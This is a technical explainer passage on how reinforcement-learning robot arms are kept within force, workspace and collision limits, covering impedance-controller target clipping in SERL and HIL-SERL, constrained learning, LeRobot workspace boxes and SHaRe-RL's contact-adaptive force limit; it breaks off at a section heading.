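# Force, workspace and collision limits in reinforcement learning on real robot arms

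## How a learned policy drives a robot arm, and where limits can be set

Reinforcement learning produces a control program by trial and error. Engineers define a numerical score for outcomes, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its attempts score well. On a robot arm, those attempts are physical movements. The method is both most appealing and riskiest for jobs that require the arm to keep touching things, such as insertion, assembly, polishing or wiping. It appeals because the forces in these jobs depend on friction and small misalignments that engineers can rarely model beforehand. Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Towards Safe Embodied Intelligence* (2026), notes that an exploring robot may collide too hard, jam, damage the workpiece, or behave unpredictably when conditions change.

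Laboratories and factories therefore limit how hard the learning program may make the arm push, where the arm may go, and what it may come near. Some of these limits hold on every movement from the first minute of training, while others describe only how the arm tends to behave once it has learned. To tell them apart, it helps to know how a learned program's commands reach the motors.

### Learning to plug in a connector

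Pushing an electrical connector into its socket is a standard test. The fit is tight, and the gripper hides the pins from the cameras. *ContactDP* (2026) tested a diffusion policy, another kind of learned controller, on an industrial arm, and even slight misalignment made the parts catch on each other.

In *Learning to Leverage Compliance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a real arm on four such tasks, including one with an aviation plug. Their set-up illustrates the basic terms.

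The *state* is everything that determines what happens next, including the friction in the socket and the exact points of contact. The robot never has all of this information. It has only an *observation*, which here consists of three camera images and 18 numbers giving the tool's pose (its position and orientation), its velocity, and the forces and torques on it. The *policy* is the learned function that turns this observation into an *action*. Here, an action is a motion of the end effector (the gripper or tool at the end of the arm) of at most 5 mm along each axis and 0.03 radians (under two degrees) about each axis. The *reward* is a score that adds 1 point when an image classifier detects that the plug is fully inserted and subtracts 0.01 for every command, with a further penalty for high contact forces. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends with success or after 150 commands, about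 15 seconds. A *reset* then returns the arm and the parts to a starting position.

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Wang and colleagues set γ to 0.97. A success 33 commands away then counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, so training strongly favors policies that succeed quickly.

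The policy has to vary its motions to find out which ones achieve this. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a free software package for training real robots, uses an algorithm that draws each action at random from a distribution and adds a bonus for keeping that distribution broad. A random 5 mm step is harmless in open air but puts a sideways load on the pins when the plug is half inserted. Exploration therefore produces unplanned contact. For insertion, training beforehand cannot simply remove this contact, because the policy has to learn about the edge of the socket.

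Human help reduces the problem. Wang and colleagues provided 40 successful demonstrations per task, and an operator with a hand controller could override the policy during training. But corrections tend to come after contact has begun. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose tasks include plug and USB insertion, notes that the robot easily gets stuck when alignment or contact control is inadequate.

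### From the policy to the motors

The policy runs a neural network on camera images and issues perhaps ten commands a second, each a target for the end effector. A low-level controller, a fast, fixed program, then calculates the motor torques that pull the arm towards the target. In Luo and colleagues' design, the controller runs 1,000 times a second, so each command from the policy applies for 100 controller cycles. *USER* (2026), a more recent training system, uses the same rates on a Franka research arm. On a cheaper arm, it sends position targets to a controller that runs 200 times a second.

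The gap between the policy's rate and the controller's matters for safety. At 5 mm per command and ten commands a second, the tool moves at 50 mm/s along an axis, or 0.05 mm per cycle of a 1,000 Hz controller. If the plug hits the rim of the socket just after a command, the policy cannot respond for a tenth of a second. Any limit on the force as it builds up must therefore act in the fast layer or be built into the mechanics of the arm.

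The usual choice for the fast layer is *impedance control*, which makes the arm behave like a spring and damper pulling towards the target. In the form that Ulmer, Aljalbout and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robotic Manipulation Skills Using an Adaptive Force-Impedance Action Space*, give, with the signs rearranged, the controller commands a force

F = K (x_target − x) + D (v_target − v)

where x and v are the tool's present pose and velocity, K is the stiffness and D the damping. A matrix that relates joint motion to tool motion, the Jacobian J, converts this force into joint torques: τ = JᵀF.

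If the stiffness is 2,000 newtons per metre and a plug has stopped 10 mm short of its target, the spring term is 2,000 × 0.010 = 20 N, roughly the weight of two kilograms. At 200 N/m, the same error gives 2 N.

A softer spring needs a target further beyond the plug to produce the same force. If the plug needs 8 N to seat, the target has to lie 4 mm beyond it at 2,000 N/m and 40 mm beyond it at 200 N/m. At the lower stiffness, friction along the way also leaves the arm visibly off course. Luo and colleagues describe the same trade-off for circuit boards, where a controller that is too stiff might bend fragile pins and one that is too soft struggles to move the part into position quickly. Ulmer and colleagues prefer an arm as compliant as the task permits, because that can prevent damage in unexpected collisions.

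Stiffness alone does not limit the force, because the force also depends on how far the target is from the arm. Suppose a plug is blocked, the stiffness is 2,000 N/m, and the policy keeps commanding "5 mm forward". If each new target is measured from the arm's actual position, the distance stays at 5 mm and the spring force at 10 N. If it is measured from the previous target, the distance grows with every command, reaching 50 mm and a spring force of 100 N after one second (ten commands). Reference limiting caps this growth by keeping the target within a set distance of the arm's current pose.

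The formula includes only the force that the controller commands. When a moving arm strikes something, the arm's mass adds a short peak in force that the formula omits. The formula also does not apply to every robot. A plain position controller tries to reach its target whatever is in the way, so a target inside a hard surface produces large forces. Wang and colleagues used a related scheme, admittance control, which measures the contact force and shifts the commanded motion to yield to it.

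### Seven places for a limit

Between the learning algorithm and the room in which the robot stands, there are seven places where a limit can sit.

| Place | In the connector task | What it can promise |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Deduct points for high force | Nothing about any single attempt |
| Learning objective | Keep the average force cost within a budget | An average, if training succeeds |
| Action range | Allow at most 5 mm of motion per command | The size of each command from the first attempt; force only indirectly |
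| Low-level controller | Lower the stiffness or cap the spring force | The force that the controller commands, but not the peak of an impact |
| Safety layer | Clip targets to a permitted region (a workspace box), or check each action against a model (a shield) | As much as its model and sensors allow |
| Certified safety functions | Stop the arm when the robot's own monitoring detects excess speed, force or travel | A stop that does not depend on the learning software |
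| Fences and people | Put a barrier round the cell and an operator at the stop button | Distance from bystanders; for the plug, a late rescue at best |

Real systems combine several of these limits. Wang and colleagues' robot has force penalties in the reward, a cap on each action, a compliant controller, fixed workspace and speed limits, and a human operator. How tightly systems restrict movement also varies widely. Wang and colleagues' policy can move the arm anywhere inside the workspace, in steps of up to 5 mm. By contrast, He and Deng (2026), in *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion*, let a simulated arm depart from a preplanned path by at most 0.5 mm and 0.75 degrees on each axis. This leaves much less room for a harmful action but requires the path to be nearly right, which it is in their simulation because the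 software supplies the exact position of the socket.

The first two rows of the table differ in kind from the rest. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a review, ranks methods by safety level. Penalising dangerous actions only encourages safe behaviour, which is Level I. Methods that certify a learned controller or modify its output typically reach Level II or III, which offer guarantees that depend on how much the designer knows about the robot and what kinds of uncertainty are present.

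### Penalty, constraint and enforced limit

The simplest way to discourage force is to subtract it from the reward. Training then maximises a single sum, in which other rewards can outweigh the force penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that loses 100 points for a collision but may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere, if the penalty has the wrong scale, or if its estimate of future reward is poor.

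Wang and colleagues' published settings allow a rough calculation of the same trade-off. Pushing sideways at full speed against a resistance of 10 N reduces the reward by about 0.12 points per command, ignoring torque. Finishing in 30 commands rather than 60 adds about 0.3 points, including the effects of the discount and the time penalty. Two such pushes, each lasting one command, would therefore increase the total reward if they saved three seconds (30 commands). The robot was not observed doing this.

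On the aviation plug, sideways force in Wang and colleagues' successful trials peaked at 3.1 N on average, compared with 9.8 N for HIL-SERL, the human-assisted learning system of *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The admittance controller, which makes the arm compliant, probably accounts for most of this difference. The HIL-SERL comparison lacked both that controller and the force penalties. When Wang and colleagues kept the controller and removed both force penalties, the median peak over all attempts was 3.39 N, compared with 3.30 N with the penalties.

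The penalties did reduce how long the arm kept pushing. Sideways force accumulated over an attempt fell from a median of 5.2 to 3.6 newton-seconds, and its 90th percentile fell from 41.9 to 6.9. This benefits the connector, but the penalties do not cap the force. The main force penalty reaches full strength at 3 N, and more than half of the attempts exceeded that. The paper states that the method "does not impose hard force constraints".

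Making the penalty larger helps only up to a point. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on learning under constraints, notes that a smooth penalty, such as a squared one, typically reproduces a true constraint exactly only as its weight goes to infinity. Large weights make the learning signal noisy and can leave the policy overly cautious. When inserting a connector, an overly cautious arm would avoid force by never pushing the plug all the way in.

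*Constrained reinforcement learning* keeps the two quantities apart. Each step yields a reward r and, separately, a cost c, for instance the newtons by which the contact force exceeded 15 N. The problem becomes

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

where d is a budget that the designer sets. The designer no longer has to guess how many points a newton is worth. A common solution method introduces a multiplier λ, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) interprets as the price of violating the constraint. The algorithm adjusts this price during training in response to violations, raising it while the cost is over budget.

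On a physical robot, the algorithm raises the penalty only after violations have occurred, so the connector has already taken the load. The constraint also applies only to an average. Ignoring discounting, an average excess of 0.1 N per attempt could mean 99 insertions within the force limit and one that exceeds it by 10 N. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) notes that even an optimal solution can satisfy the constraint while individual runs violate the limit, and it replaces the average with a condition that must hold at every step. This condition is stricter, but meeting it still depends on what the policy has learned, unless something outside the policy also checks the actions.

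Limiting the average cost is sometimes appropriate. *ProSh* (2025) gives a small example in which the best policy within budget takes an action that incurs a cost half the time, for an expected reward of 0.5 at an expected cost of 0.5. A conventional shield would block that action every time and so miss the best solution. This is a fair objection to the shield if the cost is wear on a gripper pad, but a weak one if the cost is a blow to someone's hand, because a low average does not reduce the harm to the person who was hit.

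The third option is to *enforce* the limit with fixed code that alters or stops any command that breaks it, whatever the policy has learned. A simulation by He and Deng combines an enforced limit with a learned one. Their policy chooses a controller gain, which determines how stiffly the arm responds, and is also given a maximum force along the insertion axis. The controller clips the gain to a permitted range at every step, but the policy learns the force limit only through penalties. Across five training runs, the policy inserted the peg without breaking the force limit in an average of 85.8% of attempts, compared with 50.1% for a fixed gain in the middle of the range. In the remaining 14% or so of the policy's attempts, the arm failed to insert the peg, exceeded the force limit, or both.

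Simply clipping the contact force as well as the gain would not have worked better. Software can set the gain directly, but the contact force also depends on position error, friction and contact geometry. Code can limit what the controller commands, and the force on the socket can be inferred from that limit with some assumptions about the arm's speed and mass. Most disputes about whether a robot's force is "guaranteed" are about those assumptions.

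There is still a case for penalties. *Position* (2025) argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning generally, but concedes that penalties fit standard training methods and often work adequately, that constrained training may oscillate or diverge, and that a constraint satisfied on training data may not hold on new data. It maintains that convenience does not justify turning a non-negotiable requirement into a trade-off. That seems right for robot arms, but the non-negotiable limits should also not depend on training at all. A penalty is then useful for making the policy gentle enough that the enforced limits seldom have to act.

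### Workpiece, robot and person

An enforced limit may still restrict the wrong quantity. In their survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) distinguish several definitions of safety instead of giving a single one. One concerns physical interaction and bounds the size of a force, how fast it rises, its impulse (force accumulated over time) and the energy the robot puts into its surroundings. Another is stability, meaning that the arm settles and does not oscillate. A third requires joint angles, speeds, torques and contact forces to stay within bounds throughout the task. Others define safety by the probability of failure, or by the effects on people, including comfort and trust as well as injury.

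Meeting one definition of safety does not imply meeting another. For example, the survey notes that a provably stable controller can still exceed a force limit while returning to rest after a disturbance. The survey also distinguishes *semantic* safety, which is choosing a sensible plan, from *physical contact* safety, which is carrying it out within limits on force, speed and region. According to the survey, no published study is known to show that a verbal instruction such as "do not exceed 5 N" by itself reduces measured contact forces on real hardware. The survey also treats *safe exploration*, while the robot is still learning, separately from *safe execution* afterwards, and a policy that inserts plugs gently after training may have bent many pins while learning.

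Three things need protection, and each can be damaged in a different way. The workpiece is usually the most delicate. A force that would not hurt a person's forearm can bend a row of pins, so a robot set up to be safe around people may still ruin circuit boards.

A robot arm can be damaged even without a large force at the tool. A workspace box for the end effector doesn't constrain the rest of the arm, so the elbow may still hit a shelf or a joint may reach the end of its travel. Zhang and colleagues note that limits on the tool can permit joint positions that the arm cannot safely take, while limits on the joints can permit excessive force at the tool. A force sensor at the wrist measures forces beyond the wrist but cannot detect a collision further up the arm. The Franka arm in *USER* has torque sensors in all seven joints, which might detect such a collision.

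Any part of a person's body may touch any part of the machine at any moment. The effect of a given force also depends on the area it acts on. Spread over ten square centimetres of palm, 20 N is a pressure of 0.02 newtons per square millimetre, but the pressure is a thousand times higher on the one-square-millimetre tip of a connector pin. A force cap chosen for the flat of the gripper may therefore be inadequate when the gripper holds something sharp, so ISO 10218:2025, the safety standard for industrial robots, addresses pressure as well as force.

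## SERL and HIL-SERL: capping contact force by limiting the controller's target

SERL and HIL-SERL train policies by reinforcement learning on physical arms, so random movements early in training can push the arm into real circuit boards. Luo and colleagues (2024) therefore built a force limit into SERL's low-level controller, where it applies from the first command, regardless of what the policy has learned. HIL-SERL, a successor published the same year, keeps this limit for most tasks and adds an operator who corrects the robot during training.

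### How the clip works

Ten times a second, SERL's policy sets a new target by outputting a displacement from the tool's current pose. The controller smooths the jump from the old target to the new one. Every millisecond, it measures the tool's pose p, computes the error e = p − p_ref between that pose and the target, and limits e to a maximum size Δ. It uses this limited error in the spring-and-damper formula. If the target is 20 mm ahead and Δ is 5 mm, the spring pulls as though the target were 5 mm ahead.

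In open air, the clipped target advances as the arm moves, so after enough cycles the tool reaches the position the policy commanded. When a hard surface stops the arm, the clipped target stops too. The spring force then stays at k_p·Δ, where k_p is the stiffness and Δ is the clipping limit, however long the policy keeps commanding the arm to push.

Since each displacement starts from the arm's current pose, a blocked arm's target is never more than one action ahead, even without the clip. The clip's effect therefore depends on how much smaller Δ is than the largest action. At a stiffness of 2,000 N/m, a blocked 20 mm action would produce 40 N without the clip, 10 N with Δ at 5 mm, and 0.2 N with Δ at 0.1 mm.

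Luo and colleagues plotted the controller's behaviour along the vertical axis in two trials. In one, they commanded the tool to move past a hard surface, and the controller kept the target just beyond the tool's actual position. In the other, they moved the tool quickly through open air, and the clipping did not interfere with the movement. The plots confirm that the code clips the target, but they show only positions, not contact force.

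The controller package includes *test.py*, a demonstration script for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used collection of free robot software. The script sets Δ to 5 mm for position and 0.04 radians, about 2.3 degrees, for rotation. Each direction has its own setting, so a user could allow a firm push downwards but only a light one sideways, which would suit a connector with fragile pins. Because the limits are separate, a diagonal position error can reach √3 × 5 mm, or about 8.7 mm, which gives about 17 N at a stiffness of 2,000 N/m.

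Luo and Xu's *SERL Franka Controllers* explains how to change these values from Python while the controller is running. This is convenient in a laboratory, but it makes the clip an ordinary software setting. A typing mistake could loosen it tenfold, and no independent monitor would detect the change.

### The published bound and the steady force

From |e| ≤ Δ, Luo and colleagues derive a limit on what the spring and damper together can command:

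F ≤ k_p·Δ + 2·k_d·Δ·f

Here k_d is the damping and f is the controller's frequency. The first term is the spring's force at its full permitted stretch. The second is the largest possible damping force, which depends on how fast e changes. In one cycle of 1/f seconds, e can at most go from −Δ to +Δ, so its maximum rate of change is 2Δf.

The damping term can be much larger than the spring term. For example, if k_p = 2,000 N/m, k_d = 89 N·s/m, Δ = 5 mm and f = 1,000 Hz, the spring term is 2,000 × 0.005 = 10 N and the damping term is 2 × 89 × 0.005 × 1,000 = 890 N. (The damping is close to 2√2,000, the value at which a one-kilogram mass on this spring settles fastest without overshooting.) The formal bound is 900 N, ninety times the force with which the arm would press steadily on a surface.

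The arm will not come near 900 N. The damping term reaches 890 N only if the error swings from one extreme to the other within a millisecond, a speed of 10 m/s. The arm cannot move that fast, and the smoothing should keep the target from doing so. The 900 N figure comes mostly from assuming the largest possible jump between two readings. Its damping term would double if the controller ran at 2,000 Hz, although the arm would behave much as before. While the arm pushes steadily, e is constant, so the damping term is zero and the commanded force is 10 N.

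How far the force can briefly rise above 10 N depends on which velocity the controller damps. Luo and colleagues' formula uses the rate of change of e, which includes any movement of the target. Many impedance controllers damp only the arm's measured velocity. In those controllers, a jump in the target does not itself change the damping force, which only resists the arm's motion. With these gains, that force is about 4.5 N at 50 mm/s and zero when the arm is stationary. The commanded force along one axis could then exceed 10 N only while something was pushing the arm away from its target.

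The choice matters for free movement as well. Luo and colleagues state that the clip does not hinder the policy's movements through open air as long as

M·|Δ| ≥ |a|_max

where M is the number of controller cycles per policy command, typically 100, and |a|_max is the largest action. With Δ at 5 mm the left side is 500 mm, far more than a policy would command in a tenth of a second. Even with Δ at 0.1 mm it is 10 mm.

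This condition covers only distances, not how quickly the shortened spring can move the arm. Covering 5 mm in every one-millisecond cycle would mean travelling at 5 m/s. If the controller damps the arm's own velocity, the arm stops accelerating once the damper balances the spring, at a speed of k_p·Δ/k_d. With the illustrative gains, that is 112 mm/s for a Δ of 5 mm but only 2.2 mm/s for 0.1 mm, which would make the approach to the socket very slow. ROS's script raises the target in steps of 20 mm, well within the condition, yet it prints a message to expect slower motion because the clip limits the maximum force. Anyone adopting the method should therefore measure the free speed at the chosen Δ and not rely on the inequality alone.

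### Why the limit sits in the fast loop

Clipping in the fast loop lets the policy take large steps through the air while the controller applies the small limit in contact. Restricting the policy itself to small actions would be simpler, but Luo and colleagues reject this because a circuit board may tolerate so little force that Δ has to be, by their account, on the order of micrometres. Training with actions that small would take very long or become unstable. Even at 0.1 mm per command, the policy would need 500 commands, or 50 seconds, to cover a 50 mm approach, while attempts at inserting a memory card in HIL-SERL end after 100 commands.

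Lowering the stiffness would also reduce the force, but friction would then leave the arm further from its target. Luo and Xu present the clip as a way to keep the arm stiff and accurate while limiting how hard it pushes. Engineers mostly choose gains for learned policies by rule of thumb, soft for contact and stiff for precision, and the clip reduces the conflict between the two.

The clip can also make a task impossible, since an arm limited to 10 N cannot seat a connector that needs 15 N. The designer has to know the required force beforehand and use the same Δ for both the search for the socket and the final push, which is one reason other systems change the force limit on contact.

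The remaining alternative is to measure the force and stop when it gets too high. Luo and colleagues argue against relying on a sensor because force and torque readings can be noisy, and suitable hardware and calibration are hard to get right. They add that even with a good threshold, someone has to decide how the robot should move when it reaches the threshold so that the policy can keep learning. This second reason is stronger, because clipping the controller's target needs no separate reaction: the arm just stops pushing harder. The noise argument applies less to a backup stop set well above normal working forces, which could catch impacts that the clip misses. SERL's policy also observes force and torque readings, so the researchers considered the signal good enough to learn from.

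### Forces that the clip does not limit

The bound limits only the force that the controller commands, and a moving arm's momentum can push the contact force above it. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the arm acts like a 3 kg mass at the tool and hits the rim of a socket at 50 mm/s, and that the contact yields by 1 mm for every 100 N. If the contact is treated as a spring of stiffness k, the impact force peaks at v·√(m·k), or about 27 N, nearly three times the 10 N of steady pushing. The peak comes roughly nine milliseconds after first touch, probably before the policy issues its next command. A smaller Δ reduces the peak only indirectly, by slowing the approach. Some learned behaviour creates more chances for such impacts. When HIL-SERL's two arms got stuck while fitting a car dashboard, the policy quickly lifted both and approached again.

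If the elbow hits a shelf, the tool stops too, so the clip still caps the spring force and the joint torques that come from it. But the elbow can press harder than the tool because it is closer to the joint's axis. Pushing with 10 N at a tool 60 cm from the axis takes 6 N·m of torque, and the same torque pushes with 20 N on an obstacle 30 cm from the axis. The Franka arm also has seven joints, one more than it needs to position and orient the tool, and the controller adds "nullspace" torques that adjust the arm's posture without moving the tool. The published bound doesn't include these torques. In tasks with two arms, each controller limits the push of its own arm, but the clip doesn't prevent the arms from hitting each other.

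The clip does not apply to two of HIL-SERL's tasks, whipping a single block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan. Both need sudden acceleration, so the policy commands forces and a torque directly, ten times a second, and the controller converts them into joint torques. There is no target pose and hence no distance to clip. Instead, the range of values that the policy may choose limits the force. These tasks involve the arm's most violent motions but have the fewest protections, because the clip is absent and *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* describes human intervention in them as difficult and undesirable.

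Luo and Xu describe the clip only for the impedance controller. Their package includes a second controller, which drives the arm to fixed joint positions between attempts, so the arm may press much harder against an object left in its way during a reset. The package also normally requires a real-time operating system, one with guaranteed timing, which rules out installing Nvidia's CUDA software for training on the same computer. Luo and Xu's workaround is to ignore the timing requirement, but the clip then runs in a loop that may miss its deadlines. RLinf's *Real-World RL with Franka*, a guide to a newer training framework, instead puts the arm's controller on a separate small computer and recommends the real-time system.

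### Workspace boxes

The clip limits how hard the arm pushes, but not where. A workspace box limits location by keeping the commanded tool position within a fixed range along each axis. *LeRobot*, a free robot-learning library with its own version of HIL-SERL, relies heavily on such boxes. LeRobot's *HIL-SERL Real Robot Training Workflow Guide* has the user find the limits by steering the robot through the space that the task needs, using a second "leader" arm that the robot copies. Meanwhile, a script supplied with LeRobot records the lowest and highest tool positions and joint angles, for 30 seconds by default. The user then copies the numbers into a configuration file.

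In the guide's example, the resulting box measures 8 cm by 28 cm by 7 cm. The example also shows how easily a box can end up slightly wrong. The operator's lowest point was 33.6 mm high, but the configuration file rounds this to 30 mm, so the policy may go 3.6 mm lower than the operator did. If the operator had just touched the table, the policy could command a position inside it. An impedance controller with a stiffness of 2,000 N/m would then press on the table with about 7 N, but a plain position controller could press much harder. The guide's sample output for the joints also swaps the maxima and minima, giving −20 and 50 respectively.

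The box has no practical effect until the user enters limits, because its default range of −1 m to +1 m on each axis extends beyond the reach of the small SO-100 arm the guide is written for. The default step is 20 mm per axis. At ten commands a second, this allows 200 mm/s along one axis, four times the speed in the connector example in the first section.

LeRobot's guide overstates the protection from bounding the actions when it says this "guarantees safety". The bounds keep the commanded tool position inside a box, but the cube, the table edge and possibly the operator's fingers are also in that box. Limits on x, y and z also don't restrict the tool's orientation. The guide lists bounds on joints and tool position, cropped camera images and monitoring as its safety tools, but has no equivalent of SERL's limit on spring force. Luo and colleagues write that their clip works on any torque-controlled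 robot, but LeRobot controls its low-cost arms by sending position targets to their servos.

Workspace boxes make learning easier because the policy wastes fewer attempts in places where it cannot earn a reward. *Real-World RL for Manipulation with HIL-SERL on LeRobot SO-101*, an account of a personal project with a similar low-cost arm, gives some informal evidence. A policy trained for 16 hours in simulation failed on the real arm and needed about four more hours of training there before it could pick up the cube. Training from scratch on the real arm, with tighter workspace bounds, also produced a working policy. Other things differed between the runs, so the project doesn't show how much the bounds contributed.

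### How a person takes over

In HIL-SERL, an operator watches the robot during training and holds a SpaceMouse, a knob that senses pushes and twists in every direction. While the operator moves it, the operator's actions replace the policy's, and this can happen several times in one attempt. In LeRobot's version, the operator takes over by pressing a trigger on a gamepad or the space bar on a keyboard. With the SO-101 leader arm, the leader follows the robot while the policy controls the robot, so the leader is already in the right position when the operator takes hold of it and the handover is smoother.

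An operator takeover stops a bad movement and also supplies training data. The system stores the operator's actions both with the original demonstrations and with the robot's own experience. It stores the policy's own actions before and after the takeover only with the robot's experience. Each training step draws half its examples from each store, so the operator's corrections get extra weight in training.

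This creates a risk if the operator helps too much. The algorithm estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. If a person regularly takes over for long stretches and finishes the task, the algorithm overestimates the value of situations that the policy cannot yet handle, and training can become unstable. The researchers advise against repeated long interventions that end in success, and found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise left it alone. LeRobot's guide recommends letting the policy explore by itself for the first few episodes. It also warns that setting the initial randomness too high can make interventions ineffective.

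Teaching the policy conflicts with preventing damage, because the operator should tolerate some clumsy attempts early on, when the arm is least predictable. The operator's reaction time is also a limit. In the 0.3 seconds someone might need to respond, a tool moving at 50 mm/s travels 15 mm and the clip acts 300 times. The operator is better suited to stopping longer-lasting problems, such as a card twisting in the gripper or an arm about to leave its useful region. In contact tasks, the operator's commands pass through the same impedance controller as the policy's, so the clip also limits the force caused by the operator's mistakes.

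The HIL-SERL paper also reports results for a second set of policies trained with HG-DAgger, a method that imitates the operator's actions. HG-DAgger received the same number of episodes and a comparable number of interventions, but succeeded in 29% of memory-card insertion trials, compared with 100% for HIL-SERL. The paper attributes the gap to inconsistencies in people's corrections, which imitation copies, whereas reinforcement learning evaluates every action by the reward and can discard poor corrections. The comparison supports this explanation, but the experiment did not vary the quality of the corrections, so it does not show how poor they can be before HIL-SERL's performance drops.

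### What the robots learned, and the missing force measurements

SERL started each task with 20 demonstrations. It learned to insert a component into a circuit board in 20 minutes and to press a cable into a clip in 31 minutes. For moving an object between two bins, it trained two policies in 105 minutes, one to move the object and the other to move it back and reset the task. All the policies succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials. Researchers at the University of Washington used the software to train a peg-insertion policy in 19 minutes, and it also succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials.

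HIL-SERL covers harder tasks than SERL. In the table, "imitation" means HG-DAgger, except in the last two rows, where it means copying a fixed set of demonstrations.

| Task | Training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL | Spring force clipped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card insertion | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | Yes |
| Solid-state drive assembly | 1 h | 79% | 100% | Yes |
| Grasping and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | Yes |
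| Clipping a USB cable | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | Yes |
| Shelf: two side panels | 2 h and 1.75 h | 77% and 79% | 100% | Yes |
| Shelf: top panel | 1 h | 35% | 100% | Yes |
| Car dashboard, two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% | Yes |
| Timing belt, two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% | Yes |
| Whipping out a Jenga block | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% | No |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 100% | No |

A hundred successes in a row are impressive but still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The researchers also varied the starting conditions only modestly and did not test in unstructured surroundings.

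Human input was essential to these results. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot failed every trial on the three tasks tested this way (the memory card, the dashboard and the pan). The reward probably explains much of this, since it is positive only when the task is complete and random movements almost never complete a dashboard. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the robot succeeded in 48% of trials on the memory card, 0% on the dashboard and 100% on the pan. So a person has to stay with the robot while it learns difficult contact tasks.

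In several tasks, people also reached into the arm's working area to reset the objects. Jenga training took 10,000 commands in attempts of 20 commands each, or about 500 resets by hand. During robustness tests, people forced the grippers open while the robot was working. Limiting the controller's target to protect circuit boards will probably also soften some contact with a hand, but neither paper assesses contact with people.

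Neither paper reports a peak contact force or a training run without the clip. Luo and colleagues call the clip "crucial" for learning tasks with a lot of contact, but this judgement comes from their practice, and their published results cannot show how much damage it prevented or whether the policies would have learned without it. After HIL-SERL had assembled parts of a computer, the machine booted, which the researchers took as a sign that training had not harmed the delicate components. Those parts still worked, but the paper gives no count of bent pins or replaced parts during training. Wang and colleagues later measured HIL-SERL's peak forces on the aviation plug, but in a different set-up, so their figure does not test the bound for the Berkeley controller.

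Other groups still use that controller. RLinf installs it for training on Franka arms and reports that a robot learned peg insertion and a charger task within an hour each. RLinf's guide requires arm firmware older than version 5.9.0 for the controller, so a laboratory with newer firmware would have to port the clip on the controller's target or write its own, and then recheck the resulting forces.

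## Connector and peg insertion: force limits outside and inside the learning algorithm

SERL and HIL-SERL keep the controller's target within a fixed distance of the tool, so the same limit applies in open air and against a socket. *SHaRe-RL* (Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the limit depend on the measured contact force. For its arm, a small industrial robot called the UR3e, the limit is 30 N along each axis in open air and falls towards 5 N after contact.

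Both designs limit force outside the learning algorithm. Other researchers let the policy adjust the arm's stiffness and include force in what it learns by using penalties, predicting risk, or ending attempts early.

### A limit that shrinks on contact

For each axis, the SHaRe-RL controller computes

F_lim = α(|F_meas|) · F_max

where F_meas is the contact force at the wrist sensor, F_max is a fixed maximum, and α is a factor that equals 1 without contact and falls as the force rises. The paper suggests

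α(F) = α_min + (1 − α_min) · e^(−F/θ)

Here θ sets how quickly the factor falls, and α_min is a floor that it never goes below.

Suppose the policy keeps pushing as hard as the limit allows against a rigid surface. In the paper's idealised model, the force measured at one step equals the force commanded at the step before, so each limit determines the next. The force settles at the value F* that reproduces itself:

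F* = α(F*) · F_max

With F_max at 30 N and a desired F* of 5 N, α(F*) must be one sixth. The engineer picks a floor and solves for θ. For example, a floor of 0.15 gives a θ of about 1.27 N. If the first measured contact force is the full 30 N, the limit drops to 4.5 N, and its next values are 5.24, 4.91 and 5.04 N.

The sequence converges because small errors shrink at each step. Near F*, each step multiplies the error by α′(F*) · F_max, so the sequence is stable if |α′(F*)| · F_max < 1. For the exponential rule, the left side equals (F* − α_min · F_max)/θ. In the example, this is 0.5/1.27 ≈ 0.39, so each error is about 39% of the previous one, with the opposite sign.

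The rule fails without the floor, α_min. With α_min at zero, a steady force of 5 N requires a θ of about 2.79 N, and the multiplier becomes 1.79. A 30 N contact would then cut the limit almost to zero, the arm would stop pushing, the measured force would vanish, and the limit would return to 30 N. In this model, the arm would strike the connector repeatedly. For these two forces, α_min has to be above roughly 0.104.

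On the real arm, noise, smoothing and the UR3e's own force controller can make the contact force differ from the commanded force. Stranghöner and colleagues tested the rule by commanding 20 N downwards against a rigid stop. Over 20 trials, the measured force took an average of 0.303 seconds to settle within 1 N of the 5 N target. After that, the mean error was 0.004 N, with a standard deviation of 0.37 N.

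This is good evidence for the steady force. But 0.3 seconds is about 150 cycles of the 500 Hz controller, far longer than the idealised model predicts, and the force on the connector may exceed 5 N during that time. The published averages don't show the peak force. The paper describes the interaction forces as provably bounded, but the proof that they settle at 5 N assumes ideal contact. Without that assumption, the rule still caps the command at 30 N, and impacts can add to that.

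The rule also needs a working force sensor, which SERL's clip does not. The limit stays at 30 N if the sensor wrongly reads zero, or if the elbow hits a shelf, which the wrist sensor cannot detect. Since each axis has its own limit, a connector already under 5 N from above can still face the 30 N limit at its first sideways touch. Stranghöner and colleagues saw no problems from the separate limits, but contact in their task was mostly vertical.

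The main benefit of adaptive limits over a fixed limit is that the arm can move freely before contact. Operators steering the arm to record demonstrations succeeded every time with adaptive limits and took 4.5 seconds on average. With limits in the style of HIL-SERL, they succeeded in 90% of attempts and took 5.2 seconds, and every failure was a timeout. The comparison does not cover how hard the arm pressed.

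### Training on the Harting connector

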